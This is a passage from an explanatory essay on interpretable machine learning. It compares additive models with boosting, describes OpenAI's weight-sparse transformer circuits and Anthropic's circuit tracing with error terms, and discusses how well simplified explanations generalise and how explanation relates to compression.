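Some researchers try to recover the lost accuracy while keeping the curves readable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, which lets a feature have different curves under different conditions. A model of bicycle rentals could have one curve for the hour of the day on working days and another at weekends. CALM closed a median of 31% of the gap between additive models and XGBoost in classification and 37% in regression, where the output is a number. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, it closed 62% of the gap with an average of 4.6 such conditional effects and 85% with 9.8, so the more accurate version gave readers about twice as many effects to follow.

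No single simple method is a safe default either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best in regression. In classification, there was no stable ranking, and dataset characteristics didn't predict which method would do best. Methods that search for sparse models, such as optimal trees, took much longer to train.

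For tables of meaningful features, an additive model is often nearly as accurate as a complex one, and sometimes just as accurate, but a developer has to test this on each dataset. The evidence is less favourable for models as small as the scorecard, which Lundberg and Lee's claim fits best.

### Making a language model readable

No known small model matches a large language model. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to the problems being "non-noisy". A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so there may not be a large set of equally good models.

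This explanation suits images better than text. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and many words can follow the same sentence, so their task is noisy in Rudin's sense. The more likely obstacle to replacing them is the other condition in her argument, that simple models must be able to approximate complex ones. No short list of rules predicts ordinary text nearly as well as a large network.

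One response is to train a language model so that people can read its parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with many others. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, which left only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

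They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's parts while keeping the rest of the network severely reduced performance, which is evidence that the model used those parts.

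In one task the model must close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to choose the matching closing mark.

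Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

The models are also only partly readable. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the model uses only nine of them to close a quotation. Someone who understands the circuit can predict how the model closes a quotation but not what it will write in general, so the whole model doesn't explain itself by Lipton's standard of simulatability.

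### Building a readable stand-in

The other response is to keep the capable model and build a surrogate for its internal workings. Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to one for a single quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests are more demanding than a comparison of outputs because the two models must respond alike to changes in their internal signals.

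In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a component called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate some of a language model's layers using features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. Replacing the original layers with it gives a "replacement model", which is meant to work for any prompt but reproduces the original model imperfectly.

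To explain a particular prompt, they build a local version. They take the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output was wrong:

error term = original layer's output − transcoder's output

The local version then matches the original exactly on that prompt, by construction. Suppose one number in the original layer's output is 7 and the transcoder gives 5. The error term is 2, and 5 + 2 = 7. If the original gives 4 on another prompt and the transcoder gives 6, adding the same error term would give 8, which is further from 4 than the uncorrected 6.

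Exact agreement does not measure the quality of the transcoder, since even one that always output zero would match the original after correction. The more useful measure is how much of the output comes from readable features rather than unexplained error terms.

The same choice arises for the lender's model. A surrogate for all applicants is useful in new cases but makes mistakes, whereas SHAP values always add up to Ana's exact score but needn't describe anyone else's. Gao and colleagues say that Anthropic's method finds circuits for many behaviours in models the company deploys, which their own sparse models can't do. But they also say that the connections between features are so noisy across prompts that researchers have to analyse one prompt at a time to get a clean circuit, and that the method doesn't fully explain where the model directs its attention.

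### Agreement on new inputs

A simplified version of a model can match the original on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on sequences of balanced brackets and on computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or grouping similar ones together. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on inputs like those in training but less well on tests that required the models to generalise. They sometimes failed where the originals generalised correctly, and sometimes did better than the originals. Either difference would mislead someone who used the simplified version to predict the original's behaviour.

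Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested short descriptions of single weights on new text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also could apply to at most half of the text, because a rule that always applied would pass without describing anything.

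| Model | Weights with a good rule, on the text used to write it | On new text | Reliably, over ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of the story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, since almost none of the rules for Pythia-70m passed the strictest test. But 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model still had no reliable rule. The rules were also tested on new text from the same source as the old, which is easier than Friedman and colleagues' tests of generalisation. And a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

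Gao and colleagues used one of their circuits to predict an error. Their model determines whether to close a list of values with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error makes an explanation much more convincing than only reproducing familiar answers does.

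### Explanation as compression

A copy of every weight in a language model would be perfectly faithful, but it would be as long as the model. If an explanation has to be shorter than what it explains, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

Suppose someone wants to record the labels that a lender's model gives to 1,000 applicants whose files are already known. A plain list takes 1,000 bits, one per label. A crude rule might take 20 bits but get 100 labels wrong, and listing those exceptions takes about another 470 bits, for a total of 490. If the labels came from the scorecard and its formula takes 40 bits, the total is 40, because there are no exceptions. A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each could also give the same labels without exceptions, but it would take 16,000 bits. With a million applicants, the network would be much shorter than the list of labels,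 though a copy of the network would still be no shorter than the network itself.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, express a similar trade-off as a score:

log(probability that the explanation gives to the observed data) − complexity of the explanation

They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small change to it would raise its score. Such a criterion is useful because several explanations can seem to fit the same network. They cite two groups of researchers who gave apparently valid accounts of how a model performed the same task but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

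In these terms, Anthropic's error terms are like the list of exceptions. They make the account exact for one prompt, but they lengthen it, and researchers must recalculate them for the next prompt. The score also has the weakness that Friedman and colleagues found, because it uses data available when someone wrote the explanation. A rule based on applicants' district could be short and fit every past case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat success on later data as a separate virtue, which they call fruitfulness.

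Length is also hard to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, "quote detector" is a short label for a neuron, but it saves space only if the reader already knows what it refers to and the neuron does nothing else.

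A shorter description isn't always easier to understand. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws. A stenographer could have copied the records in shorthand, but this wouldn't have improved anyone's understanding of the planets. Similarly, compressing a network's file makes it shorter but even less readable.

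Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model lets people compress what they know, because they no longer need to store separately what they can predict. They also prefer compact principles, partly because they have to show their understanding to others and pass it on. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, and may end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to read.

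This is a plausible reason why large models are hard to explain, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They suggest explaining only part of what the model does, by training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusing a request. The explanation could then be shorter without being less accurate on those inputs, but researchers would have to know in advance which inputs mattered.
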